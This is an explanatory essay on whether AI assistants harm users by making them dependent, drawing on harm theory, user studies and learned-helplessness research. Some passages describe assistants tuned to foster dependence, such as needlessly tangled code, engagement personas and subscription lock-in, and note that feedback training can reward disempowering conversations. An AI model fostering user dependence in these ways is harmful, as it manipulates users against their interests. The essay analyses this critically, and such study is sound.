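# Whether Making Users Dependent on AI Assistants Is a Harm

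## What it means to depend on an AI assistant

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. People use them to write code and letters, to study, to get advice about their health or relationships, and for company. Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, said in November 2026 that ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Some of those people would barely notice if they stopped using it, but others would struggle. People disagree about whether such dependence harms users and whether a company that encourages it wrongs them.

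Two hypothetical people use the same AI assistant. One owns a houseplant shop and wants her website to stop selling plants that are out of stock. She describes the problem to the assistant and pastes the code it writes into her site. She has never wanted to learn programming. The other is in the second year of a programming degree. His coursework requires a similar script, and he gets it from the assistant in the same way and about as quickly, although he enrolled to learn to write such code himself.

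Both of them rely on the assistant. Reliance here means using an assistant's output or help in a task, whether or not one could manage without it. Even someone who asks for a spelling check relies on an assistant in this sense.

Suppose the script has a hole that lets strangers read customers' addresses, and both users run it anyway. This is overreliance, which means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would do better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same example, a programmer who accepts insecure code despite having the expertise to act differently. The paper treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. The student fits the paper's example better than the shop owner does, because he might have spotted the hole if he had read the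 code. She could not have spotted it, and her mistake, if she made one, was to hand over a job she couldn't check.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, calls this under-reliance. Under the definition it adopts, people rely on a system appropriately only if they can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system may get excellent results without meeting that standard. The shop owner doesn't meet it either, even when her code is fine.

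Dependence is reliance that is hard to end because the user lacks the ability, confidence, relationships or alternatives to do without it. We can identify it by imagining that the assistant is gone. The shop owner would hire a freelancer or buy an off-the-shelf stock plugin, at some expense and annoyance. The student would sit in an exam room unable to write anything. Both depend on the assistant to some degree, but the student depends on it far more.

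Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance and dependence can each occur without the other. They describe overreliance as a failure of judgement in a single instance, and "overdependence" as a lasting pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgement and learning. The student could check every line and catch the security hole but still depend on the assistant because he can't write the script himself. The shop owner could overrely on the assistant once, by accepting a bad script, and never use it again.

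Researchers use these words differently, so two studies of "AI dependence" can describe quite different people. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners and asked them to imagine arriving at work one day without their AI tools, a good test for dependence. The practitioners mostly described what the researchers call functional dependence: the tools had become part of their daily routine because they save time. The researchers regard this as "not inherently problematic". But a programmer who uses an assistant all day and could easily give it up next week counts as dependent in their sense and only as reliant in the sense used here. Their overreliance category is also loose, since it includes people who go to the assistant before the documentation or a colleague but still verify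 its answers, while overreliance is mostly a failure to verify.

### Forms of dependence

What is missing when the assistant goes away differs from case to case, and the forms of dependence follow from that.

A person is practically dependent when they cannot do a task, or cannot do it acceptably, without help. The student is a clear example.

A person is epistemically dependent on an assistant when they believe things on its word and cannot check the reasons themselves. The shop owner believes that her customers' details are safe because the assistant told her so. She cannot read the code, and she would have to take an explanation of it on trust too.

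Emotional dependence means needing an assistant for comfort or company so much that its absence is distressing or the need displaces other people. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to earlier research described in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Attachment alone is weaker than dependence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length report led by Google DeepMind, places attachment to an assistant on a spectrum that begins with something like a child's fondness for a toy. It uses the term emotional dependence only towards the other end, where parting with the technology becomes very hard or impossible.

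The same report is the main source for the idea of material dependence, which Gabriel and colleagues define as a relationship with an assistant that is "materially costly to exit". They imagine a visually impaired person who decides not to register for a healthcare programme that helps people find their way around cities, because their AI assistant already does this and they expect it to continue. The person's abilities haven't changed, and the assistant's directions may be perfect, but if the company withdraws the assistant, the person has no programme to fall back on. How bad that is depends partly on whether the programme still has places.

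Gabriel and colleagues are troubled that the user in this case has arranged part of their life around the assistant, while the developer has taken on no matching duty to keep it running. Developers can create this situation without meaning to and then discontinue the product because the market or the regulations changed, at little comparable risk to themselves. *The Code That Binds Us*, a conference paper by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues that develops the same chapter, argues that the relationship between a person and an assistant always includes a third party, the developer, who decides how long it can last.

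Gabriel and colleagues conclude from this that developers should at least take steps to limit the damage to users when a service ends. Developers should also ask users what they need, and offer the service only if they are competent to meet those needs. These duties are modelled on the duty of care that doctors and therapists owe. Gabriel and colleagues do not apply that framework directly to AI companies. They say only that the moral considerations behind it plausibly carry over once people depend on assistants for things essential to a good life.

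The real-world example given of material dependence is Replika, an AI companion whose maker, Luka, removed some of its features in early 2023. One user protested that Replikas were not "trivial fungible goods". The example is slightly odd, since users mostly lost companionship. The forms of dependence overlap, and one product can produce several in the same person.

### How young adults describe it

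Most definitions of AI dependence come from researchers, often from a clinical perspective. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked users instead. Between June and August 2025, they used an online questionnaire to collect written answers from 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used AI chatbots at least once a week. They recruited participants through an internal newsletter for interns and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Of the 290, 74 agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent on chatbots.

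The recurring themes in the written answers were chronic use, efficiency and delegation. Chronic use meant turning to the chatbot constantly and for any kind of question, even when it was unsuitable. Efficiency meant saving time, but often also changed the person's role. One programmer, who had gone from writing code to reviewing it, explained that "spending hours unaided on a problem has a low return on investment". Delegation went further, with participants handing over their thinking about coursework, decisions about work and health, and even their own feelings. Participants also felt that their abilities and confidence were deteriorating, though the study did not test anyone's abilities.

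By the definitions above, chronic use and efficiency are mostly signs of reliance, since a person can show both and still stop using the assistant easily. Delegation and lost confidence come closer to dependence because they make it harder to stop. One participant knew they could learn new things without a chatbot but still wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot".

The questionnaire also contained statements from existing scales, including the AI Dependence Scale, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale and the Affective Dependence Scale, which covers emotional dependence. Surprisingly, people who called themselves dependent tended to disagree with these statements, which are meant to detect dependence. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, against 1 for everyone else. Both groups gave the lowest possible median answer when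 asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access.

Milton and colleagues take this as a sign that scales modelled on substance dependence fail to capture what dependence on a chatbot is like. They may be right, but scores on the items that separated the two groups rose with self-described dependence, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. So the scales roughly match users' own accounts of who is more dependent, but set a different threshold for dependence. Some of the 74 may also have used "dependent" to mean that they use chatbots a lot. That group typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, though session length did not distinguish the groups.

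### Dependent, worse off, wronged

When Milton and colleagues asked about dependent behaviour, they reminded participants that it need not be bad, giving the example of people who depend on glasses to see. People with poor eyesight depend heavily on their glasses, but nobody concludes from this alone that the glasses have harmed them, still less that the optician has wronged them.

People arguing about AI assistants often assume that if a user is dependent, the user is also worse off for it and was wronged by whoever caused it. These are three separate claims, and each needs its own support.

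People can depend on a tool without being worse off, even if they lose a skill. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, mention people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS. In their view, this loss is not disempowering because people can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. This reasoning does not cover the loss of a skill that people need for those things.

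Nguyen and colleagues measured how people relied on AI separately from what happened as a result. They analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had held with Character.AI and Replika, two services people use for companionship. They defined emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, because a definition based on accepting wrong answers would not fit comfort. Signs of emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm appeared in 10.5%. The harm figure is probably too low, because a neglected friend or a sleepless night appears in a transcript only if the user mentions it. Even so, treating the 63.2% as a measure of how many people were harmed would be a serious mistake.

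Whether a person is worse off also depends on which alternative we compare against. The student may do worse than he would have with an assistant that made him try first, but better than he would have with no help. Theories of harm differ on which comparison matters.

Being worse off also does not settle whether anyone did wrong. Suppose the student's lecturers warned him and the assistant offered to explain the code, but he took the finished script every time. He has lost something, but it is hard to say who else is to blame. Now suppose a company trained its assistant to write needlessly tangled code so that the shop owner had to come back for every small change. She would have come back anyway and loses nothing she can point to, but she might still be angry to find out, and it is not obvious that she would be mistaken. The possible wrong to the visually impaired user comes later, and lies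 more in carelessly withdrawing the assistant than in making it useful enough to depend on.

The company's state of mind matters to this last question, although it makes no difference to the student's position in the exam room. A company may cause dependence without foreseeing it, as when it builds a coding assistant for professionals and never considers that students might use it. It may also foresee dependence without intending it. Suppose it learns from its own data that students stop attempting problems, but keeps serving full solutions because most customers want them. It would be just as pleased if the students learned anyway. Or the company may intend dependence, and tune the assistant so that students never quite manage without a subscription. In that case, students who learned to program would have spoiled the plan.

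Gabriel and colleagues describe both ends of this range for emotional dependence. People respond to humanlike conversation largely involuntarily, so they can become dependent without anyone intending it. Developers can also encourage dependence through design choices, such as personas meant to increase engagement. "Fostering dependence" here means acting, through design, training or conversation, in ways that make a user more dependent, whether or not anyone intends it.

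A company can move along the range without changing its product, just by learning what the product does. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, looked for conversations with the potential to disempower users, meaning those that risk leaving people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that are not really their own. Such conversations don't necessarily create dependence, but some look very like it, such as those in which people copied romantic messages from the assistant word for word and came straight back for the next one. Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers commonly train assistants on human feedback, so one who didn't know about this pattern might have fostered dependence by accident. Since the result was published in January 2026, it has been harder for developers to claim they didn't know.

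## When dependence counts as a harm

Whether a year of finished scripts harmed the programming student depends on what we compare it with. In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson (2018) describes the counterfactual comparative account as probably the most widely held theory of harm. Under this account, we compare an event with what would have happened without it. The event harms a person overall if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her overall if she would have been worse off.

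Carlson distinguishes overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in one respect. Someone who breaks your leg while saving your life has probably benefited you overall but has still done you pro tanto harm. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal and receives a bonus for it. An assistant might likewise do a person's work very well while her own skill fades. Two observers who disagree about whether this harms her may agree on what happened but mean different kinds of harm.

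We also have to say whether we are asking about one script or the whole year of them. A single script probably benefited the student, since it freed his evening and writing it himself would have taught him only a little. But the whole year of scripts left him unable to program, which could have happened even if he had judged each request correctly on its own.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant to write grant applications for small charities, and with it her work adds 10 units a month to her well-being. Without the assistant, her work adds 7 if she can still write a good application herself and 4 if that skill has faded. Each month there is a 10% chance that she loses access, for example because the company suspends her account or a client forbids AI.

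She can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 a month if she lets the skill fade, and 7 if she never uses AI. An assistant that kept her in practice, perhaps by having her write the first draft, would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 − 0.2 = 9.5 a month, where the 0.2 accounts for her extra effort.

So dependence leaves her 2.4 better off than she would be without AI and 0.1 worse off than with the version that preserves her skill. People could accept all of these numbers and still disagree about whether the assistant harms her.

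The answer also depends on the chance of losing access. Each percentage point added to that chance raises the dependent user's loss by 0.06 a month, but raises the loss of the user who kept her skill by only 0.03.

| Monthly chance of losing access | Dependent use | Use that preserves skill | Never using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.88 | 9.74 | 7 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 30% | 8.2 | 8.9 | 7 |
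| 60% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7 |

Below about 6.7%, dependence is the best of the three choices, and keeping the skill isn't worth the effort. Above 50%, the dependent user would have been better off never starting. The programming student is in a much worse position than the grant writer, partly because he is almost certain to lose access on exam day.

### Which alternative to compare with

Under the counterfactual account, whether the company harmed the grant writer depends on what it would have done if it had not sold her this assistant. If it would have released nothing, she is 2.4 better off. If its engineers had finished the skill-preserving version and it would have released that instead, she is 0.1 worse off. This seems wrong, because it means that two companies could sell identical assistants to identical users, and only the one that would otherwise have released a better design would have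 harmed anybody.

A company could also say that if it hadn't sold her the assistant, a rival would have sold her an identical one. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. In Carlson's example, someone punches you and breaks your nose, but if he hadn't, somebody would have hit you with a baseball bat. The account implies that the punch benefited you. It also implies that if every AI company can truthfully say a rival would have done the same, none of them harms anyone, even if many people lose their skills.

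Carlson's own objection is that the account can give bad guidance about what to choose. Suppose you can throw a dart at one board to win $1,000 or at another to win $100. If you hit the first board, a miss would have landed in a thin outer ring worth $1,200. If you hit the second, a miss would have won nothing. The account then counts winning $1,000 as a harm and winning $100 as a benefit, though nobody has any reason to prefer the $100.

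Carlson considers repairing the account by comparing an action with the best alternative the agent had. This works for the dart throws, though he doesn't think it fixes the account for events in general. It would also stop a company from excusing itself by saying that it never planned to release the better version. But almost any product could have been a little cheaper or better, so almost every product would count as harming its users. And when the chance of losing access is only 2%, the company would count as harming the grant writer by selling her the version that preserves her skill.

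Another possibility is to compare the grant writer's situation with the one she was entitled to. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, held that "one can harm another by denying him what is due to him", even if he ends up no worse off than before. The standard example is a doctor who negligently cures less of a patient's illness than she should have. If the company owed the grant writer an assistant that kept her in practice, it harmed her by supplying one that didn't.

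Tahzib points out that on Raz's view we have to settle what people owe each other before we can say who has harmed whom, so harm cannot explain those duties. Critics therefore argue in a circle if they measure harm by what developers owe and also say that developers must protect users' skills because failing to do so is a harm. The duty must come from something else, such as what the developer promised or the duty of care that Gabriel and colleagues borrow from medicine.

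The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, prefers to compare a person's situation before and after an event. He imagines a fire that burns down a house just as a second fire would have reached it. The owner is no worse off than he would have been without the first fire, but it seems absurd to deny that it harmed him. Perry concludes that a person is harmed only if they become worse off over time in some relevant interest. He adds that the counterfactual account, on its own, can't distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them.

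On Perry's view, deskilling can be a harm. The grant writer has at least a possible complaint, whatever rival companies would have done, because what she can earn on her own has dropped from 7 to 4. The student's case is harder to fit into this view because he never could program, so none of his abilities got worse. His missed learning looks like a benefit he didn't receive.

That result is awkward, because the student seems to be the one who lost more. Perry can include some cases like his, though. Perry discusses a contestant who misses a beauty pageant because somebody innocently sends her to the wrong city, and he counts her loss of that option as a setback to her autonomy and a harm. The student also lost an option, the chance to learn programming while he had teachers and time set aside for it. Nobody took it from him by force, and he could have closed the assistant at any point. But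 if the assistant led him to believe that he was learning when he wasn't, his case is quite like the contestant's.

Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, warns against stretching the before-and-after view like this. If we say someone is worse off because he was on his way to a better future, we are again comparing him with how he would have been otherwise. This seems right about the student, whose real complaint is that he would have learned to program.

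None of these baselines gives the right answer in every case. According to Carlson, Alastair Norcross thinks that facts about harm are only facts about how the outcomes of different actions compare. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him and maintains that we can still classify some acts as harmful outright. Norcross's approach is at least useful for thinking about AI dependence, because "the assistant harmed her" is hard to assess until somebody says what the alternative is, and a company and its critics will usually have different alternatives in mind.

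### Which losses are bad for a person

All of these comparisons assume we know what makes someone's life go better or worse. Does it matter if a person loses a skill they never wanted? In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg starts from the idea that harming a person means invading one of their interests. A person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out.

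Feinberg divides these interests into two kinds. Ulterior interests are a person's long-range aims, such as writing a book or raising a family, and he has them because he wants those things. Welfare interests are interests in what he needs for almost any aim, such as health and enough money, and he has them even if he doesn't want those things. The student enrolled to become a programmer, so he has an ulterior interest in being able to program. The houseplant-shop owner, who has never wanted to write code, has no such interest.

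Feinberg thinks that excellence may be good to have, but that lacking it harms only people who have a stake in it. He rejects the view that sharper judgement or more refined tastes are in a person's interest whatever she wants. Some people would apply that view to the shop owner and say she is missing something, because it is better to understand the things one runs. On Feinberg's account, we could admire her more if she learned to code, but we could not say that the assistant harmed her by making that unnecessary.

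Some abilities, such as following a contract or noticing that someone is lying, are useful in almost any life. They probably belong among the welfare interests, though Feinberg doesn't discuss them. If an assistant weakened those abilities, the user would lose something she needed, even if she said she didn't mind.

Feinberg's account has trouble with people whose wants change. He accepts that when we stop wanting a long-range goal, we no longer have an interest in it. So if a year with the assistant convinces the student that programming is pointless, his lost skill no longer harms him. That may be the right answer if he thought it over and changed his mind, but it is less convincing if he only grew used to not trying. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, treat this as a question of autonomy. They argue that an autonomous person needs both the competence to make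 decisions and values that are authentically her own, and that AI support can affect both.

One could also hold that losing an ability or a freedom is bad in itself, whatever the person wants and whatever happens next. The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, comes close to this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* presents it as a way to conceptualise well-being, poverty and similar notions that focuses on what people are really able to do and be. In Sen's best-known illustration, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could have chosen to eat more. Similarly, two people may send the same letter written by an AI assistant when only one of them could have written it herself.

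This approach doesn't require knowing what the person thinks or feels, however. Just as a bicycle adds to what its owner can do, the assistant has increased the shop owner's capabilities, because she can now run a website that tracks her stock. The grant writer has gained some capabilities and lost one, and the approach doesn't by itself settle how to weigh the gains against the loss.

Raz's account of autonomy gives another reason to care about lost options. He thought a choice is autonomous only if the person has an adequate range of valuable options. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, tests a version of this idea with a case in which someone secretly locks one of two doors and a person happens to walk through the other. If Raz is right, and if autonomy is part of well-being, she is worse off even though she never tries the locked door. Someone who has let the skill of working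 unaided lapse may be in the same position, even if she is happy with her assistant.

Bowen notes that this depends on a disputed view of autonomy. On a rival view, based on Serena Olsaretti's work, autonomy depends on how the person came to choose. The lack of an acceptable alternative wasn't why the woman at the doors chose hers, so her choice can be autonomous. Bowen also credits Ben Colburn with observing that someone can lose an option and still have an adequate range. A person who can no longer do long division can still do plenty of other things with her life. Even by Raz's standard, then, losing one skill may not reduce her autonomy, though losing a great many might.

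### Risk, harm and wrong

In a month when the assistant works, the dependent grant writer gets 10, compared with 9.8 if she had used the version that keeps her in practice. In a month without access, she gets 4 instead of 6.8. Her expected value is 9.4 a month, though she never gets exactly that in any one month. If she retires without ever losing access, she will have done slightly better than she would have with the other version.

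Has the company harmed the grant writer in the meantime by exposing her to the risk? Bowen considers a woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette with her while she sleeps. No bullet fires, and the housemate never does it again. Everyone should agree that the act is morally significant, but Bowen argues that the risk itself did not harm the woman, or that risks themselves are harms in at most a small range of cases. If she finds out and is frightened, or pays for a lock on her door, the fear and the expense are harms, but they are later effects. The grant writer might similarly worry about her account or pay for a backup subscription.

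According to Bowen, the philosopher Seth Lazar disagrees, because he thinks people who depend on luck to avoid wrongful harm have less control over their lives, and so less autonomy. Bowen replies that babies have no autonomy to lose, and that it would be odd if playing roulette with an adult harmed her but playing it with a baby did not harm the baby. This is a good objection to the claim that autonomy explains everything wrong with risk. It is less effective against the narrower claim that an adult is worse off if she has to plan her working life around a company's decisions.

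If Bowen is right, the roulette player wrongs her sleeping housemate without harming her. Harm can also occur without a wrong, as when someone innocently gives the contestant mistaken directions to her pageant. Feinberg tended to join harm and wrongdoing because he was interested in which harms the law should prevent. In an analysis that Perry quotes, Feinberg counts something as a harm only if the person who caused it acted faultily, without excuse, and in violation of the other person's rights. Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) likewise relates harm to both wrongdoing and the violation of rights. Perry removes these conditions, since a broken leg is a harm whoever is to blame for it. His usage is more convenient here because it keeps harm and wrongdoing separate.

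### The argument against fostering dependence

The case that developers harm users by fostering dependence can now be set out in four premises:

1. Fostering dependence lowers the user's unaided ability or her freedom to leave.
2. That loss is bad for her.
3. What she gains does not cancel the loss.
4. The developer is responsible for it.

If all four are true, the developer harms her.

Whether users lose ability is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the skill. Buijsman and colleagues do cite research in which auditors who had mostly worked with support software did worse at audit tasks. Freedom to leave can shrink even when ability doesn't, as it did for the visually impaired user who passed up the healthcare programme. The shop owner couldn't program before and still can't, so her unaided ability hasn't changed.

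The student's loss is bad according to almost any of the theories above. The shop owner's inability to do what she never wanted to do seems harmless, unless her website becomes so entangled with the assistant that no freelancer will work on it. The grant writer's case depends on whether she values writing for its own sake. If she doesn't, her lost skill is bad for her only because she may need it one day.

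Whether a gain can cancel a loss depends on how we count harm. If we count overall harm, we add up gains and losses, and a gain of 2.4 over life without AI easily outweighs the lost skill. Perry denies that a person's interests add up in this way. Feinberg discusses a taxi driver who carelessly breaks his passenger's leg, so that the passenger misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board. The passenger is much better off because of the accident, but Perry would still say that the driver harmed him by breaking his leg.

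Shiffrin thinks that preventing harm generally matters more than providing benefits of similar or even greater size. In one of her examples, a procedure harms a patient while giving her a benefit she never consented to. The patient may be glad of it afterwards and still be entitled to compensation. Most people who use an assistant have chosen to use it, which is an important difference. But if they didn't know that their skill would fade, they agreed to the benefit without agreeing to the loss.

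Responsibility for dependence is hard to assign because the user helps create it. Feinberg notes that people can damage their own interests through negligence, and a student who refuses every explanation and asks only for the finished script is doing something similar. The developer is more responsible if it knew users would become dependent or designed the product to make them so.

The argument is therefore strongest for a user like the student, if he didn't understand what he was giving up and would otherwise have learned to program. It fails for the shop owner. Whether it holds for the grant writer depends on how likely she is to lose access and whether the company could have sold her something better.

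### Writing, calculators and satellite navigation

A sceptic can accept every premise about lost ability and object that the same argument would make many ordinary dependences harmful. Most of us couldn't do without writing, and we need help to treat our illnesses or find an unfamiliar address. Few people think these dependences have harmed them, so the sceptic asks why depending on an AI assistant should be different.

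People have worried about such tools since at least Plato's time. In his dialogue *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus, promising that it will improve people's memories. Thamus answers that it is "an elixir not of memory but of reminding", in the translation used by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou in *The Intercepted Self*. He expects people to become dependent on writing, and complains that readers will seem wise without having been taught anything.

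Thamus's forecast about memory was reasonable, since people who can write things down have less need to learn long poems by heart. But Schiller and colleagues observe that hardly anyone today would call writing a threat to humanity, because what we now count as knowledge depends on storing it outside our heads. Thamus noticed a real loss but could not have known how large the gain would be, and critics of AI assistants could be making the same mistake.

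This comparison is somewhat biased, because the people who judge that writing was worth it grew up with it. Writing made most of their aims possible, and on Feinberg's theory their interests depend on their aims. A reciter who spent his life on oral poetry and then lost his audience might have judged differently. The success of writing is also weak evidence about whether a particular student should let an assistant do his coursework this year.

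The calculator is a closer match, and Buijsman and colleagues call it one of the best-known examples of deskilling. They concede that in many cases depending on technology makes us less autonomous in one task but more autonomous overall, because we can better pursue our higher-level goals. A programmer who can no longer code alone may have lost nothing that matters if he produces better code with the assistant than he did without it. But they make this concession only in passing. Their main argument is that AI support threatens people's ability to make decisions and form their own values, and they consider losses there much more serious than losses in coding or mental arithmetic.

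The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer a more radical defence of dependence in *The Extended Mind* (1998), where they argue that a person's mind can include things outside the body. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

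If an assistant can be part of its user's mind in the same way, then testing the user without it is like testing Otto without his notebook, or Inga after a head injury. The user's "unaided ability" would be her ability with part of her mind missing. She would not have lost the skill, because it would have moved to the assistant.

A heavy user may treat her assistant just as Otto treats his notebook, which he always has with him, consults easily, and trusts automatically. But Otto also endorsed each entry at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers mention this feature but are unsure whether it is essential. An assistant mostly produces text that its user has never seen. Trusting that text automatically is more like believing a stranger than like remembering, and it is overreliance when the text is wrong.

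If the assistant does qualify as part of the user's mind, her dependence becomes more worrying in one respect, because a company can alter or remove part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers themselves suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. The extended mind thesis is a good reason not to treat unaided performance as the only measure of ability, but it doesn't excuse a company for making users dependent and then withdrawing the product.

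People who think AI assistants differ from older tools often point to the number of tasks they cover. A calculator does arithmetic, while an assistant may write a person's emails, plan her week and advise her about her marriage. Breadth can't be the whole difference, since writing is also a tool and is involved in at least as much of life. But breadth does weaken the idea that we give up autonomy in one task to gain it at a higher level. A bookkeeper who stops adding up columns can spend the time thinking about what the accounts show. If the assistant that adds them up also tells her what the accounts show and what to do about it, she may have no higher-level task left in which to use her own ability. This objection holds for people who hand over most of a job, but it has little force for the shop owner, who uses the assistant for one website.

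Another reply is that a private company controls the assistant. Nobody owns writing, and a calculator keeps working after its manufacturer goes bankrupt. Feinberg observes that when one person depends wholly on another's help, the helper's good becomes in effect one of the dependent person's own welfare interests. A user who can't manage without an assistant has this kind of stake in its maker's fortunes and decisions.

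The company's control over price can harm the grant writer even if the service never fails. With her skill intact, she would pay up to 3 a month to keep the assistant, the difference between 10 and 7. Once her skill has faded, she would pay up to 6. If the company then charged 4, she would keep paying and be left with 6, less than the 7 she made before she used the assistant.

But a company can charge that much only if she has no alternative. Several companies sell assistants that can draft a grant application, and some models run on a user's own computer, so she could probably switch in an afternoon. Satellite navigation, an older tool, began as a service that a single government could switch off. The reply about private control therefore doesn't distinguish AI from older tools in general. It still applies where switching is hard, as it is for someone attached to a particular AI companion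 or for a business that has built everything around one supplier's system.

The most durable reply is that dependence can weaken the judgement people need to tell when a tool is wrong. Buijsman and colleagues point out that skilled people normally know when to stop trusting a tool. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, radiologists learn to recognise how an MRI scan can fail, and pilots train on what each warning light means. AI systems mostly lack such signals, so users have to notice errors themselves, which takes some of the knowledge that fades when the assistant does the work. Someone who has forgotten long division loses little by trusting a calculator, because calculators are hardly ever wrong.

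Depending on doctors is the best counterexample. Patients can't check a diagnosis either, and they would be foolish to refuse treatment until they could. But a doctor has to qualify, owes her patients a duty of care, and works among colleagues who can catch her mistakes. Where somebody competent checks an assistant's work in a similar way, depending on it needn't be any worse than depending on a doctor. The reply about judgement still holds where nobody checks the assistant's work, but it would no longer hold if assistants became as reliable as calculators at the task.

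In the worked example so far, the grant writer got 10 from a working assistant whether or not she could still write. But she might catch the assistant's mistakes only while she still has the skill. If missing them would reduce what she gets by more than 0.2 a month, she would do better to keep the skill even if she were certain never to lose access.

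## Learned helplessness and giving up sooner

One argument that fostering dependence harms users is that it leaves them less able to do things alone. A person may do badly alone because she lacks the skill or because she gives up before using the skill she has. If the programming student reads the first exam question and puts down his pen after a minute, we can't tell from his mark whether he lacked the skill or gave up too soon.

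One explanation for giving up is learned helplessness, which means no longer trying after experience suggests that one's own effort makes no difference. The term seems to suit people who can't face a task without an AI assistant, though their experience differs from that of the animals in the original experiments. Those animals stopped trying because nothing they did worked, while someone who uses an assistant could often succeed on her own but doesn't need to.

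### Dogs, noise and insoluble problems

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. They strapped each dog in the first group into a harness and gave it 64 electric shocks, which it could end by pressing a panel with its head. The second group received shocks of matching length in the same harness, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks.

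A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs from the second group failed to escape on at least nine of their ten trials. Only one dog from the third group did that badly, and none from the first group did. Since the first two groups had received much the same shocks, Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs behaved differently because of what they had learned about their control over the shocks. The second group had learned that nothing they did would end a shock, so they had little reason to try jumping.

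In another experiment, dogs learned to escape from the box before they received the inescapable shocks. These dogs still escaped normally when they returned to the box. During the inescapable shocks, they had also pressed the useless panels more often than dogs that had not learned to escape first.

Experiments on people had similar results. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) describes one by Hiroto in which some students heard a loud noise that they couldn't turn off. Later they could have stopped a noise by moving a lever, but the typical student in this group sat and listened to it. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that both inescapable noise and unsolvable problems made people worse at solving anagrams and at escaping noise.

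Abramson and colleagues revised the theory to account for how people explain their failures. In one of their examples, a father who can't save his child from incurable leukaemia believes that nobody could have, which they call universal helplessness. In another, a student who fails however hard he studies decides that he is stupid and that others could have passed. They call this personal helplessness and expect it to damage his self-esteem. How long helplessness lasts and how many areas of life it affects also depend on the explanation. A programming student who blames a bad night's sleep will probably try again tomorrow, but one who decides that he has no aptitude for anything technical may not.

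In both versions of the theory, people become helpless only if they expect their efforts to keep failing. Abramson and colleagues quote the psychologist Albert Bandura, who distinguished two reasons for this expectation. People may doubt that they can do what is needed, or they may be sure they can do it but expect it to have no effect. Someone who has relied on an assistant for a year is more likely to have the first kind of doubt, which may be accurate if they never learned the skill.

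### The theory reversed

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed the central claim of their theory. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events and that control is what an animal learns. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) explains the evidence, most of which comes from rats. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which makes the animal passive. If the animal detects that its actions end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex dampens the response.

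The researchers tested this by silencing that part of the cortex in rats that could end shocks by turning a wheel. The rats kept turning the wheel, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Activating the same region protected rats that had no control.

This change explains why the effects of inescapable shock usually fade within two or three days, which was hard to explain under the old theory if the animal had learned a lasting lesson that it was powerless. The benefits of control last much longer. Young rats that had been able to end shocks were still protected against the effects of inescapable ones 56 days later. The finding may not hold for everyone, though, because control did not protect female rats.

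### Whether the theory fits AI assistance

Baratta and colleagues define control by comparing the chance of an outcome if the animal takes a given action with the chance if it doesn't. If the two are equal for every action the animal could take, it has no control over the outcome.

Suppose the programming student ends up with a working script 95% of the time, whether he attempts it himself before asking the assistant or asks straight away. His own attempt makes no difference to whether he gets a script, just as pressing the panel made no difference to the second group of dogs. But asking the assistant makes a great deal of difference, so by this definition he has excellent control over whether he gets a script.

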